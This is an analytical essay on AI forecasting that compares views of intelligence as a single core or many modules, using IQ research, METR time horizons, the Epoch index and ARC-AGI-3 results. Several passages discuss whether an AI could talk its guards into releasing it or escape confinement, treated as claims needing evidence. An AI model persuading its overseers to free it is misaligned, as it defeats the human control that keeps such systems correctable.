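Luck is a smaller problem with AI systems than with generals, because a developer can give the same model a thousand new problems in an afternoon, and a long run of lucky guesses is very unlikely. The sceptic's other doubt, that a skilled general may be skilled only at war, is harder to remove. The sceptic suspected that generalship, chess and the mathematical theory of games have little knowledge in common. More battles won't resolve this doubt, so someone has to test the general, or the model, on a different kind of task.

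### Whether the advantage continues above the human range

Alexander then predicted that a much more intelligent machine would beat people for the same reason that people beat dogs. A dog would be a terrible general, and so, to a lesser extent, would a chimpanzee, a five-year-old and probably an adult with an IQ of 75. All of them would also be bad at chess, mathematics and politics. Training doesn't close the gap, because a dog would learn nothing about strategy from hearing Clausewitz's *On War* read aloud. Alexander saw no reason for this pattern to stop at an IQ of 100.

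The sceptic objected that some tasks have a ceiling, and a player who has reached it gains nothing from being smarter. Most older children can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent. Researchers have worked out how to force at least a draw at checkers too, so a person who looked up the right moves could not lose to a superintelligence. The sceptic wondered whether dealing with reality might be similar, with a finite list of fairly ordinary skills adding up to nearly perfect play. Bright people often master a profession so quickly that they get bored and move to another, which the sceptic took as a hint that humans aren't far from that ceiling.

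The hint is weak, because mastering what people know about a subject doesn't mean that little remains to be known. A clever physician in the year 1300 could have mastered everything in the medical books and become bored, even though nearly all of medicine's progress was still to come. Chess also counts against the sceptic. It has a ceiling in theory, but programs play far better than any person, so the best human players are nowhere near it. In mathematics, AI systems have recently solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. So Alexander's prediction has come true in at least chess and mathematics.

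It can't come true everywhere, because some tasks leave little room for improvement. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and each toss is independent. Nobody who knows only the past results can predict more than 60% of tosses correctly in the long run, and an ordinary person can match that by noticing the bias and always guessing heads. Political events may be partly like this. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance separately for each task.

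A small gap can still be valuable when a contest repeats. Someone who wins 51% of 10,000 one-dollar bets at even odds makes about $200, while someone who wins 52% makes about $400.

The sceptic also imagined an Earth where people can hold 15 items in working memory instead of about seven, live to 140 and stay in school until 45. One of them comes to our Earth at age 50. The visitor might take over the world, or might make the news briefly after a political arrest and never be heard of again. If the most valuable knowledge is also the easiest to get, the visitor would rise quickly at first and then do about as well as anyone else who knew the essentials.

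This is a better way to argue about superintelligence than asking whether "intelligence" wins, because it specifies exactly what the visitor has more of. But the visitor is one person, who has to sleep, make friends and earn trust. A company could run thousands of copies of an AI system, and we can infer little from the visitor's likely fate about what those copies could do together.

The sceptic did not find a low ceiling comforting either. If perfect play is fairly simple, programs that achieve it may not be hard to build. Those programs could still outcompete people, who carry out plans badly and have to teach everything again to each generation. A forecaster can therefore reject the idea of godlike intelligence and still expect machines to win.

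The rise of humans is another reason to take Alexander's prediction seriously. In an online discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger argued that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, so nobody should dismiss the possibility that a machine version could do the same. Rohin Shah preferred to start from the share of new technologies that have had a sudden and enormous impact, which he put at perhaps 5%. He saw no reason to move far from that figure for AI, since he doubted that a human brain was a different kind of thing from an ordinary neural network. Bensinger compared this to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books, because he thought Shah was relying on a general rate when there was more specific evidence about intelligence.

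Bensinger is right that human history is more relevant than the history of the telescope. But he conceded that AI systems will have to compete with an existing scientific civilisation, which humans never did. Our advantage over other animals also depends on language and on knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. The comparison shows that a difference in minds can matter enormously, but not how much or how quickly the next difference will matter.

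### What very high IQ does for people

The sceptic noted that most studies linking IQ to income and long life use people near the middle of the range, so they can't show what happens at the top. The sceptic guessed that above an IQ of about 135 in men, or 125 in women, more intelligence tends to bring loneliness and trouble getting on with others. This guess concerns social life, not earnings or achievement. The sceptic also thought the trouble came from being surrounded by people who can't follow one's thinking, and would mostly disappear if everyone became smarter.

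Towers (1987) proposed the idea in *The Outsiders*, an essay in the journal of the Prometheus Society, a club for people with extremely high IQs. He based it on a reanalysis of the Terman study, which followed Californian children with very high IQs from the 1920s onwards. The essay opens with William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose later life closely resembles the visitor's quiet failure, and puts his IQ between 250 and 300.

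Such numbers deserve little trust. Older tests divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a two-year-old who performed like a five-year-old scored 250. Modern tests instead report how a person ranks among other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, only about one person in a billion would reach 190, and a score of 250 would require far more people than have ever lived. Alexander's claim that intelligence clearly brings power if it means an "IQ of at least five digits" has the same problem. XiXiDu asked whether any such thing exists, and it doesn't as a rank among people. A claim about machines far above the human range needs some other measure, such as the share of problems they solve.

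On achievement, the evidence in the thread favours Alexander. Another reader cited a 2011 paper by Gensowski and colleagues on the earnings of high-ability men, and said that income keeps rising with IQ up to the top of the scale. That paper also used the Terman study, so both sides drew on the same group of people. The reader added that the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed children with exceptional test scores into adulthood, found something similar.

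The reader also quoted a review of research on gifted children. According to the review, David Lubinski and his colleagues found that even above an IQ of about 120, differences in ability predict who earns advanced degrees and patents. Some psychologists had proposed that extra intelligence stops helping people do creative work above that level. The review gives two reasons why earlier studies missed the effect above 120. Their tests were too easy to separate the very able from the extremely able, since both could get full marks. The studies also ended too soon, because a patent can take decades to appear.

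The sceptic accepted these findings but replied that patents and money don't make people happy, and that doing better isn't the same as dominating. The second point is fair. XiXiDu had gone further, claiming that very high IQ isn't correlated with power. Someone answered that the world's hundred most powerful people surely have a higher average IQ than the hundred least powerful. Neither gave data, but simple arithmetic shows how both impressions could arise.

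Suppose IQ and power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3. People three standard deviations above average in power, roughly the top one in 740, will have an average IQ only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, or about 114. Yet each extra IQ point in this example helps just as much at 150 as at 100, so a president with an unremarkable IQ is no evidence that extra intelligence stops helping. But intelligence accounts for only 9% of the variation in power here, and the other 91% comes from everything else, including health, family and luck.

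We can't learn much about machines from any of this, because even the most gifted people think at about the same speed as everyone else, live about as long, and can't copy themselves.

### Human feats that look like magic

The argument has continued in much the same terms. In 2025 a LessWrong contributor responded to someone who had said that "intelligence is not magic", and that a superintelligent AI therefore couldn't do anything very strange. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* accepts that nothing can break the laws of physics, but describes five people who do things that most of us would have called impossible:

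- Trevor Rainbolt plays GeoGuessr, a game of working out where a photograph was taken. He once named Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.
- Stephen Wiltshire drew New York in detail, on paper nineteen feet long, after 20 minutes in a helicopter.
- Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents at chess at once while blindfolded.
- Chris Voss, a negotiator for the FBI, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone.

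The contributor argues that if people can do this much, an AI could do things that seem even stranger, such as talking its way out of confinement.

Readers challenged most of the examples. The Rainbolt video shows his best guesses, and he credits his skill to deliberate practice. Guzmán's brother ran the business, and suitcases of cash bought the prison staff's cooperation. A camera can record a skyline, and strong chess players already learn to picture the board in order to think many moves ahead. The bank robbers may have been surrounded, in which case Voss convinced them of something true. One reader asked whether a chess program that can beat Carlsen is smarter than he is, and answered no.

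These objections mostly succeed because they replace "intelligence" with practice, money, equipment or a favourable situation. A reader added a better case for persuasion. Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary, had no large sums of money, but he won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact an underground group outside. Like the general's four victories, this single case is weak evidence because it was chosen for its success, and nobody has counted the prisoners who tried the same thing and failed.

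The best defence of the post came from a reader who said that one person with one extreme skill changes little, but a system with all such skills would be completely different. Such a system could also use several skills at the same time, or run many copies of itself. Another reader noted that a company that hired Elon Musk would get at most sixteen hours a day from him, whereas an AI with the same skills could work as a thousand of him.

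Critics asked why anyone should expect one system to acquire all these skills, and the post's author answered that language models already have above-average knowledge of many fields. They do, but broad knowledge is not the same as exceptional skill. In mid-2025, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4,085 points per guess on a version of GeoGuessr that doesn't let players look around. The author thought matching Rainbolt at his best would take between 4,700 and 4,800. AI systems trained only for the game had beaten him years earlier. A perfect guess scores 5,000, so no system can beat him by much on that measure.

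### What a claim of advantage should state

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that those who fear AI catastrophe treat intelligence as a cornucopia, a black box that pours out new discoveries. Not everyone who uses the word does this. One reader of the 2012 post listed the advantages an AI might have over people: thinking perhaps a billion times faster, remembering everything, never getting bored, correcting its own faults and reading databases directly. Each may be exaggerated, but each is a specific claim about a mechanism, and the claim would lose its meaning if the mechanism were replaced with "magic".

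Anyone who claims that a machine will have an advantage because it is more intelligent should therefore specify the task, the mechanism or track record that gives reason to expect success, and the limits that data, time and physical work impose.

A track record can justify predicting that a person or system will succeed, even if nobody knows how they will do it. Before a chess match, nobody could predict Garry Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would have played as well as he did. But from his record against strong opponents, people could predict that he would win. If a system has no record at a task, its results on similar tasks are the next best evidence, and that evidence becomes weaker as the tasks become less alike.

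Better reasoning can't always make up for missing data. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Instruments ten times as accurate would then extend the useful forecast by less than a week, because the error would grow back to its old size after about 3.3 doublings. A more intelligent forecaster with the old instruments might correct mistakes in the model, but couldn't recover details of the atmosphere that no instrument had recorded.

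Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for thinking and eight for laboratory work and trials. If a machine does the thinking instantly, the drug still takes eight years, so progress is only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a fraction x of the work can't be sped up, progress can't become more than 1/x times as fast. People who expect more from AI reply that x isn't fixed, because a better chemist wastes fewer experiments. If better thinking also halves the physical work, the drug takes four years, and progress is 2.5 times as fast. The forecast then depends on how many experiments were avoidable, which chemists can investigate, and not on how intelligent the machine is.

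The same standard applies to the claim that an AI could talk its guards into releasing it. Anyone who makes it should specify who the guards are, what they know and what they stand to lose. They should also give evidence of how often the system changes the minds of people in a similar position, compared with skilled human persuaders, and account for rules such as requiring two guards to agree. Someone who replies only that intelligence isn't magic doesn't meet the standard either, because that is true of every machine and doesn't identify anything that would stop the AI.

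## What each view tells a forecaster to measure

Forecasters with different views of intelligence should measure different things. If general intelligence has a single core, the most important event will be when that core starts working, so a forecaster should watch for sudden gains on many unrelated tasks. If intelligence is a useful summary of many mechanisms, a forecaster can fit a trend to an index and extend it. If it consists of many modules, or of abilities that no single scale can combine, the forecaster has to predict each ability separately and find the one that will arrive last.

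### When the last ability arrives

Suppose a job needs five abilities, and a forecaster expects machines to acquire them in 2026, 2027, 2027, 2028 and 2033. The average date is about 2028, but no machine can do the whole job until 2033.

The average is still useful for forecasting job losses. Machines will have four of the five abilities by the end of 2028. If each ability accounts for a fifth of the work, a firm could then keep one employee in five to do the work machines can't. Many people could lose their jobs about five years before a machine can replace the last employees. A forecaster needs the last date instead to estimate when a company could run with no staff.

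Someone who believes in a single core should be suspicious of a list with such a large gap. If one mechanism produces all five abilities, improving it brings all of them closer, so the dates should cluster unless the last ability has to wait for something else, such as better robots. On the many-modules view the gap is unsurprising, because nobody may yet have collected the data that the last module needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people will probably stay ahead at some things for as long as AI systems differ from brains in architecture.

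Forecasters can easily leave an ability off the list. Someone who lists what a translator does might remember grammar and vocabulary but forget asking the client what an ambiguous sentence means. Adding a missing ability can only move the forecast later, so this method tends to give dates that are too early. It can also give dates that are too late, because employers can redesign a job so that nobody needs the hardest ability. For example, cashiers no longer had to know the prices once shops put barcodes on their goods.

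The dates are also uncertain, and the uncertainty can compound. If a forecaster is 90% sure that machines will have each of the five abilities by 2030, and the five are independent, the chance of having all five by then is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a single breakthrough would deliver all five, the chance is still 90%.

### Independent and shared failures

The same arithmetic applies within a single task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the failures always coincide, so that the model gets either every step right or every step wrong, it succeeds 95% of the time. If half of the risk at each step comes from a shared cause and half is independent, it succeeds about 75% of the time.

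A model can misunderstand the assignment, which spoils every step, or make an arithmetic mistake in one step that needn't affect the others. Both kinds of failure are common, so an average score per step is not enough to predict how often a model will finish a long task.

A result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, shows how much this can matter. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI tested the model on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, and it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If it is equally reliable on every question and its failures are independent, it must be right about 91% of the time on any one attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. But the result also fits a model that always answers the same 62.5% of the questions correctly and always misses the rest. Running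 the model several times and taking the most common answer would make it much more reliable in the first case but would not help in the second.

If failures are independent, halving a model's failure rate per step also roughly doubles the length of task it can manage. With a 5% chance of failure at each step, a model has an even chance of completing about 13.5 steps. At 2.5%, it has an even chance of completing about 27. If developers halved the failure rate at regular intervals, task length would therefore double at regular intervals too, without the model gaining any new ability.

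### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes the best-known time horizons. These usually give the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizons of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

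A forecaster can extend this trend directly. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, one working day, would need 4.3 doublings to reach a working month of 160 hours, which would take about 17 months. But most employers need a model to succeed more than half the time. If failures are independent, the task length a model can complete 80% of the time is only about a third of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% reliability pushes the forecast date back by about half a year.

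The trend line also depends on how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing half-hour ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, even though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who fits one line to the whole series may mistake a peculiarity of the tasks for a change in the pace of AI.

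On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. METR had to estimate how long some of this work would take, so errors in those estimates carry over into the horizons.

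Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and programming. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

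This matters most to a forecaster trying to predict when machines will master the last ability a job requires. If a research job needs both programming and judgement, a time horizon measured on programming tasks gives a date only for programming, which machines will probably master first.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the published trends are too optimistic even for programming. It cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out most of the mess of ordinary work. Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. It also fell behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress.

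Naam's criticism is plausible, but four months is a short test because METR's trend predicts only one doubling in that time. A company's employees may also give models harder and vaguer assignments as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were getting better quickly.

### How the Epoch index has done as a forecast

A forecaster who accepts the useful-summary view would naturally track the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a record when they came out. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

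The effect of a 14-point gain depends on the benchmark. Such a gain raises a model's score from 50% to about 95% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a slope of 0.21, but only from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

Epoch AI also published the range in which the next record should fall on any given date, with 90% probability. The newest model used to fit the line came out in June 2026, so the two records that followed are a fair test of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give both scores:

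| Model | Release | Value on the trend line | 90% range | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 174 |

Astra was within the range, and Fable 5.2 was at its upper edge, about 6 points above the line, or roughly five months of progress at the usual rate. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is just one data point. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index at about the same time. The change moved most strong models' scores by about a point, which is enough to determine whether Fable 5.2 was inside the range.

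It is therefore too early to say whether progress has sped up again. The measured rate depends heavily on the starting point. Up to Fable 5.2, the index rose at a rate of 28 points a year counting from the June 2026 record, 22 from the April 2026 record, and 19 from GPT-5 in August 2025. Unreleased models, which the public index leaves out, provide some further evidence. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a METR investigation of Anthropic found that abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

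Extending a trend fails when the trend changes, and this one has already changed once. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the old rate from the April 2024 record of about 128 would have predicted a score of about 148 for November 2026. The actual score was 26 points higher, a difference of more than three years of progress at the old rate. Nobody made this forecast, because the index didn't exist yet, but it shows that a range calculated from past scatter doesn't account for the possibility of a new training method.

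Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024, which is some evidence that the change was not a quirk of one index. Epoch AI notes that both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. If these caused the change, one idea improved scores on a wide range of tests. That fits the single-core view better than the claim that innovations almost always apply narrowly, although a training method can improve thousands of modules at once.

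Another problem is that indices disagree. After the switch to the new method, Epoch AI put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. On the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes, the two models tied at 53, though Astra did the work for about 40% of the cost. Both results can be right because the indices contain different tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict this kind of disagreement between two good models with different strengths. The 99% accounts for uncertainty about the score on Epoch AI's scale, but not about whether that scale includes the right tests.

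### Looking for a threshold

Fable 5.2 is also a useful case for anyone watching for a core to form, because its score was unusually high for its date and it improved surprisingly in a field far from programming. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores from the launch. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

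| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | – | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | – | 74.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| Robot control (RoboDojo) | 27.6 | 64.9 | 29.8 | – |

The model's score for controlling a simulated two-armed robot more than doubled from one version to the next. Anthropic says the model improved even on robot tasks it had never explicitly trained for, and beat most systems built specifically to control robots. If that is right, it is good evidence of transfer.

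But the rest of the table doesn't look like the result of crossing a threshold, because a core that had just started to dominate should have had broader effects. The gain in programming was 14 points, compared with 37 in robot control, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still did slightly better at business workflows. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* concludes that the model isn't noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and is worth using mainly for very difficult, complex or long tasks.

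To search rigorously for a threshold, a forecaster would have to write down the expected range of scores on several unrelated tests before a model comes out. Suppose each of five tests has a 5% chance of a score above its expected range. If the results are independent, the chance that all five scores exceed their ranges is about one in three million, so that result would be very strong evidence of something new. If the scores all tend to rise together, the chance could be nearly 5%, and the same result would be much weaker evidence. The forecaster therefore needs tests whose scores don't normally rise together, and a robot control test may be a better choice than a fourth programming test.

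Even this method may give a warning too late if, as Ruthenis expects, a weak core has almost no visible effect. He has more hope for tools for examining a model's internal workings.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to measuring what a core is supposed to do. The latest in the series that began with Chollet's puzzles, it measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills in unfamiliar, abstract environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000.

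The index rose far too slowly to predict the increase in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Its record was about 159 in March, and Astra's score is 169. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI puzzles, a gain of 10 points would have raised a score of 0.50% to about 4%, and a gain of 14 points, a full year of progress, would have raised it to about 9%. Either ARC-AGI-3 scores rise much more steeply with general ability than scores on the older puzzles do, or models improved far more at this kind of task than they did overall.

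Scores on a test can rise steeply when each problem requires many steps to go right. If a puzzle takes ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves the puzzle 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves it 60% of the time. ARC Prize doesn't score the test this way, but the example shows how a score can jump without a fundamental change in any part of the system. A sudden rise on one hard test is therefore weak evidence that a new core has formed.

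GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives this score. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, passes on its actions and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% came from a Provider Adapter, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the model ran at its maximum reasoning setting on the Standard harness, so a lower reasoning setting doesn't explain the lower score.

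A gap of 37 points between two tests of the same model has two possible explanations. The model may have had the ability all along but lost track of what it had learned because of the Standard harness. Or the adapter may have solved part of the problem, for instance by selecting which information to keep. We can't tell from the scores which is right. In both cases, the ability to solve the puzzles belongs to the model and the software together, much as a person's ability to do long division may depend partly on having pencil and paper.

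The right harness depends on what the forecaster wants to measure. Comparing companies or tracking how fast models are improving requires keeping the harness the same, so 62.7% is the better figure for those purposes. The best available harness is more relevant for estimating what someone could do with Astra today, because a user who wants the job done will choose it. The gap also means that abilities can improve suddenly between releases, if engineers write a better harness for an old model. A trend fitted to release dates will miss these improvements.

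Neither score shows that Astra can do most human work. Live Science reports that with the adapter, Astra was more efficient than people on 96% of levels and took about half as many actions. But ARC Prize says a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed environments where the same action always has the same result. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but EconoTimes notes that the company gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work.

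### High scores and unfinished jobs

Epoch AI has compared its index with whole jobs by giving models some of its own work. In October 2026 it tried six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether AI could automate the organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the answer as "not yet".

Newer models did no better by this standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index and four others, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The last-ability method would predict this result, because the index can rise by many points while one missing ability, such as recognizing a misleading chart, keeps a model from doing the job properly.

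The index may still help predict performance on real work even if every model fails, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show improvement below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 90 out of 100 and models improve from 40 to 85, they fail both times, but the index might predict that improvement well. To predict when models will pass, a forecaster needs their scores and the particular faults that are keeping those scores down.

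A model can score higher than earlier ones and still be worse at some things. In *AI #197*, thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways, and still prefers Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one user's opinion, and OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite for some kinds of professional work. In law, for example, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many assignments as Fable 5.2, on a test that gives zero for any submission with a serious factual error. Both can be true if the model improved at some things and got worse at others, in which case a single score is a poor guide to whether a particular user should switch.

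### Hanson's "centuries"

Hanson, the best-known defender of the many-modules view, wrote in a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". That was a poor guess about timing, and it can make the view look worse than it deserves. He was thinking of economic value, since he began from the fact that people then did most of the mental tasks worth doing.

Hanson's prediction hasn't failed yet, because only twelve years have passed, he wrote "may", and the best models still can't do Epoch AI's work to the standard of its employees. But forecasters can score it without waiting two hundred years, by comparing how likely today's AI systems would have been if he was right with how likely they would have been if human-level software was only decades away.

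Suppose that in 2014 someone thought "centuries" was four times as likely as "decades". Suppose also that systems as capable as today's were 20 times as likely to exist by 2026 if the answer was "decades". The odds then change from four to one for "centuries" to five to one against, so its probability falls from 80% to about 17%. The factor of 20 is a guess, and people who think current systems are a dead end would choose a smaller one. But it is hard to find a reasonable factor that leaves "centuries" more likely.

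Scored separately, his claims about how progress would happen have done better. The switch to reasoning models is a good test because it was probably the most important innovation of the period. OpenAI released the first two, one of them o1-preview, in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had reasoning models of their own, and three of those models had already passed o1-preview's score, according to Epoch AI's figures. Since then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all held the record on the index, and no small project has suddenly pulled ahead of the rest.

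The same episode counts against Hanson's claim that there is "no one place to improve" intelligence, because a single change in how developers train models seems to have more than doubled the rate at which the record rises. Hanson was right that such a change would spread quickly, but he probably underestimated how much one change could achieve.

### Ruthenis on scaled language models

Ruthenis's forecast is harder to score because he gave no date or probability. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), he wrote that language models were not generally intelligent and that scaling them up wouldn't make them so. He also admitted that a large enough collection of modules might amount to general intelligence in the limit.

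Part of Ruthenis's evidence is now out of date. He thought the 2023 models' ideas seemed stale, and noted that people had got no scientific breakthroughs from them. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report is accurate, the proof is a breakthrough. But a person was involved, and the proof settles an old question, whereas Ruthenis said that inventing a new field of science would be definitive proof of general intelligence.

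It is also unclear whether developers have only scaled up the language models Ruthenis had in mind. He thought that making AI pursue goals effectively might take a new idea as important as the transformer. Reasoning models still begin as language models, but developers then use reinforcement learning to train them to solve problems. If the record had continued to rise at the rate of models without this training, it would have been about 146 in November 2026 instead of 174. Ruthenis could fairly say that scaling alone was running into trouble and that a different kind of training produced the additional gain. His critics could reply that the change was much smaller than he led people to expect, because developers kept the same basic networks and added a new stage of training.

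His theory predicts a sharp jump in ability if that new stage created a core. The first reasoning models made a small jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the index, beating the previous record of 130 by about a year's progress at the old rate. After that the record rose faster than before, but along a fairly straight line. This looks more like the effect of a useful new method than the crossing of a threshold.

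People who have used the newest models still disagree about whether these models are generally intelligent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people may look back on it as the first AGI. thezvi reports that Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Ruthenis can't accept "almost", because he treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. Yet users keep finding it the most accurate description. This is only modest evidence against his view, because he could say that a very large set of modules would also look almost general.

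His claim about language models is best scored as open, and his prediction of a jump has so far not come true. The claim remains open partly because he didn't state it in a testable form. A forecaster who shared his view could have named a task, a date and a harness. One version might be that no language model will learn an unfamiliar profession from its textbooks alone, without retraining, before 2030.

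## Whether AI can rapidly improve its own intelligence

Human researchers have directed most of the progress that METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index measure. If AI systems take over much of the research, each improvement could speed up the next, and a trend fitted to past data would badly underestimate later progress. How likely this is depends partly on whether a system has to improve one mechanism or thousands to become more intelligent.

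### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

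Good's argument, up to the word "unquestionably", doesn't depend on what intelligence is. The machine beats people at everything by definition, so it can design machines whether its abilities come from one core or ten thousand modules. Good also didn't treat intelligence as one basic thing. His paper includes a theory of how the brain physically represents meaning and memory, because he thought designers would need to understand more about brains or thought.

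An AI that can improve itself may not do so fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion. It might, for example, take ten years to make itself 1% better. The size and speed of the gains depend on what has to change inside the machine. If most of its ability comes from one mechanism, a single discovery could improve everything it does, including its search for the next discovery. If its ability is instead spread across thousands of modules, most discoveries might improve only one small part.

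Good's definition also places the start of the explosion later than necessary. It requires a machine that surpasses people at everything, but AI could speed up AI research long before it surpasses them at the last remaining ability.

### Whether a single core makes takeoff faster

DragonGod argues in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* that whether intelligence is compact (one basic thing) or an ensemble of many mechanisms largely determines whether a fast takeoff is possible. The argument starts from the claim that in many domains, each gain in predictive accuracy is worth much less than the one before. If intelligence is an ensemble, a gain in one domain doesn't carry over to others, so a developer soon runs out of valuable improvements and has to pay to master the next domain. Investors would then earn more elsewhere, for example in energy production, and the lack of investment would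 slow AI down further. If intelligence is compact, a gain carries over to many domains, even new ones, so it is worth far more.

Suppose an insurer earns an extra $1 million from the first improvement in its storm forecasts, and each later improvement is worth half as much as the one before, so all the later ones together can never add more than another $1 million. If every improvement also worked in 99 other equally valuable domains, the maximum total gain would rise from $2 million to $200 million. That is a much better reason to invest, but the total is still limited. Transfer makes each gain more valuable without making the next one any larger, so a compact intelligence could also run out of worthwhile improvements.

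DragonGod admits that parts of the argument rely on posts that weren't yet published, and that the steep fall in returns applies where people use predictions much like bets, as insurers do. A slight edge in accuracy can be very valuable in a contest where the winner takes nearly everything. DragonGod also grants that mental skills other than prediction may not have diminishing returns. A reader added that a bettor's profit depends on the skill of the people betting against them. Returns might therefore grow quickly as a machine approaches human ability and shrink only after the machine surpasses it.

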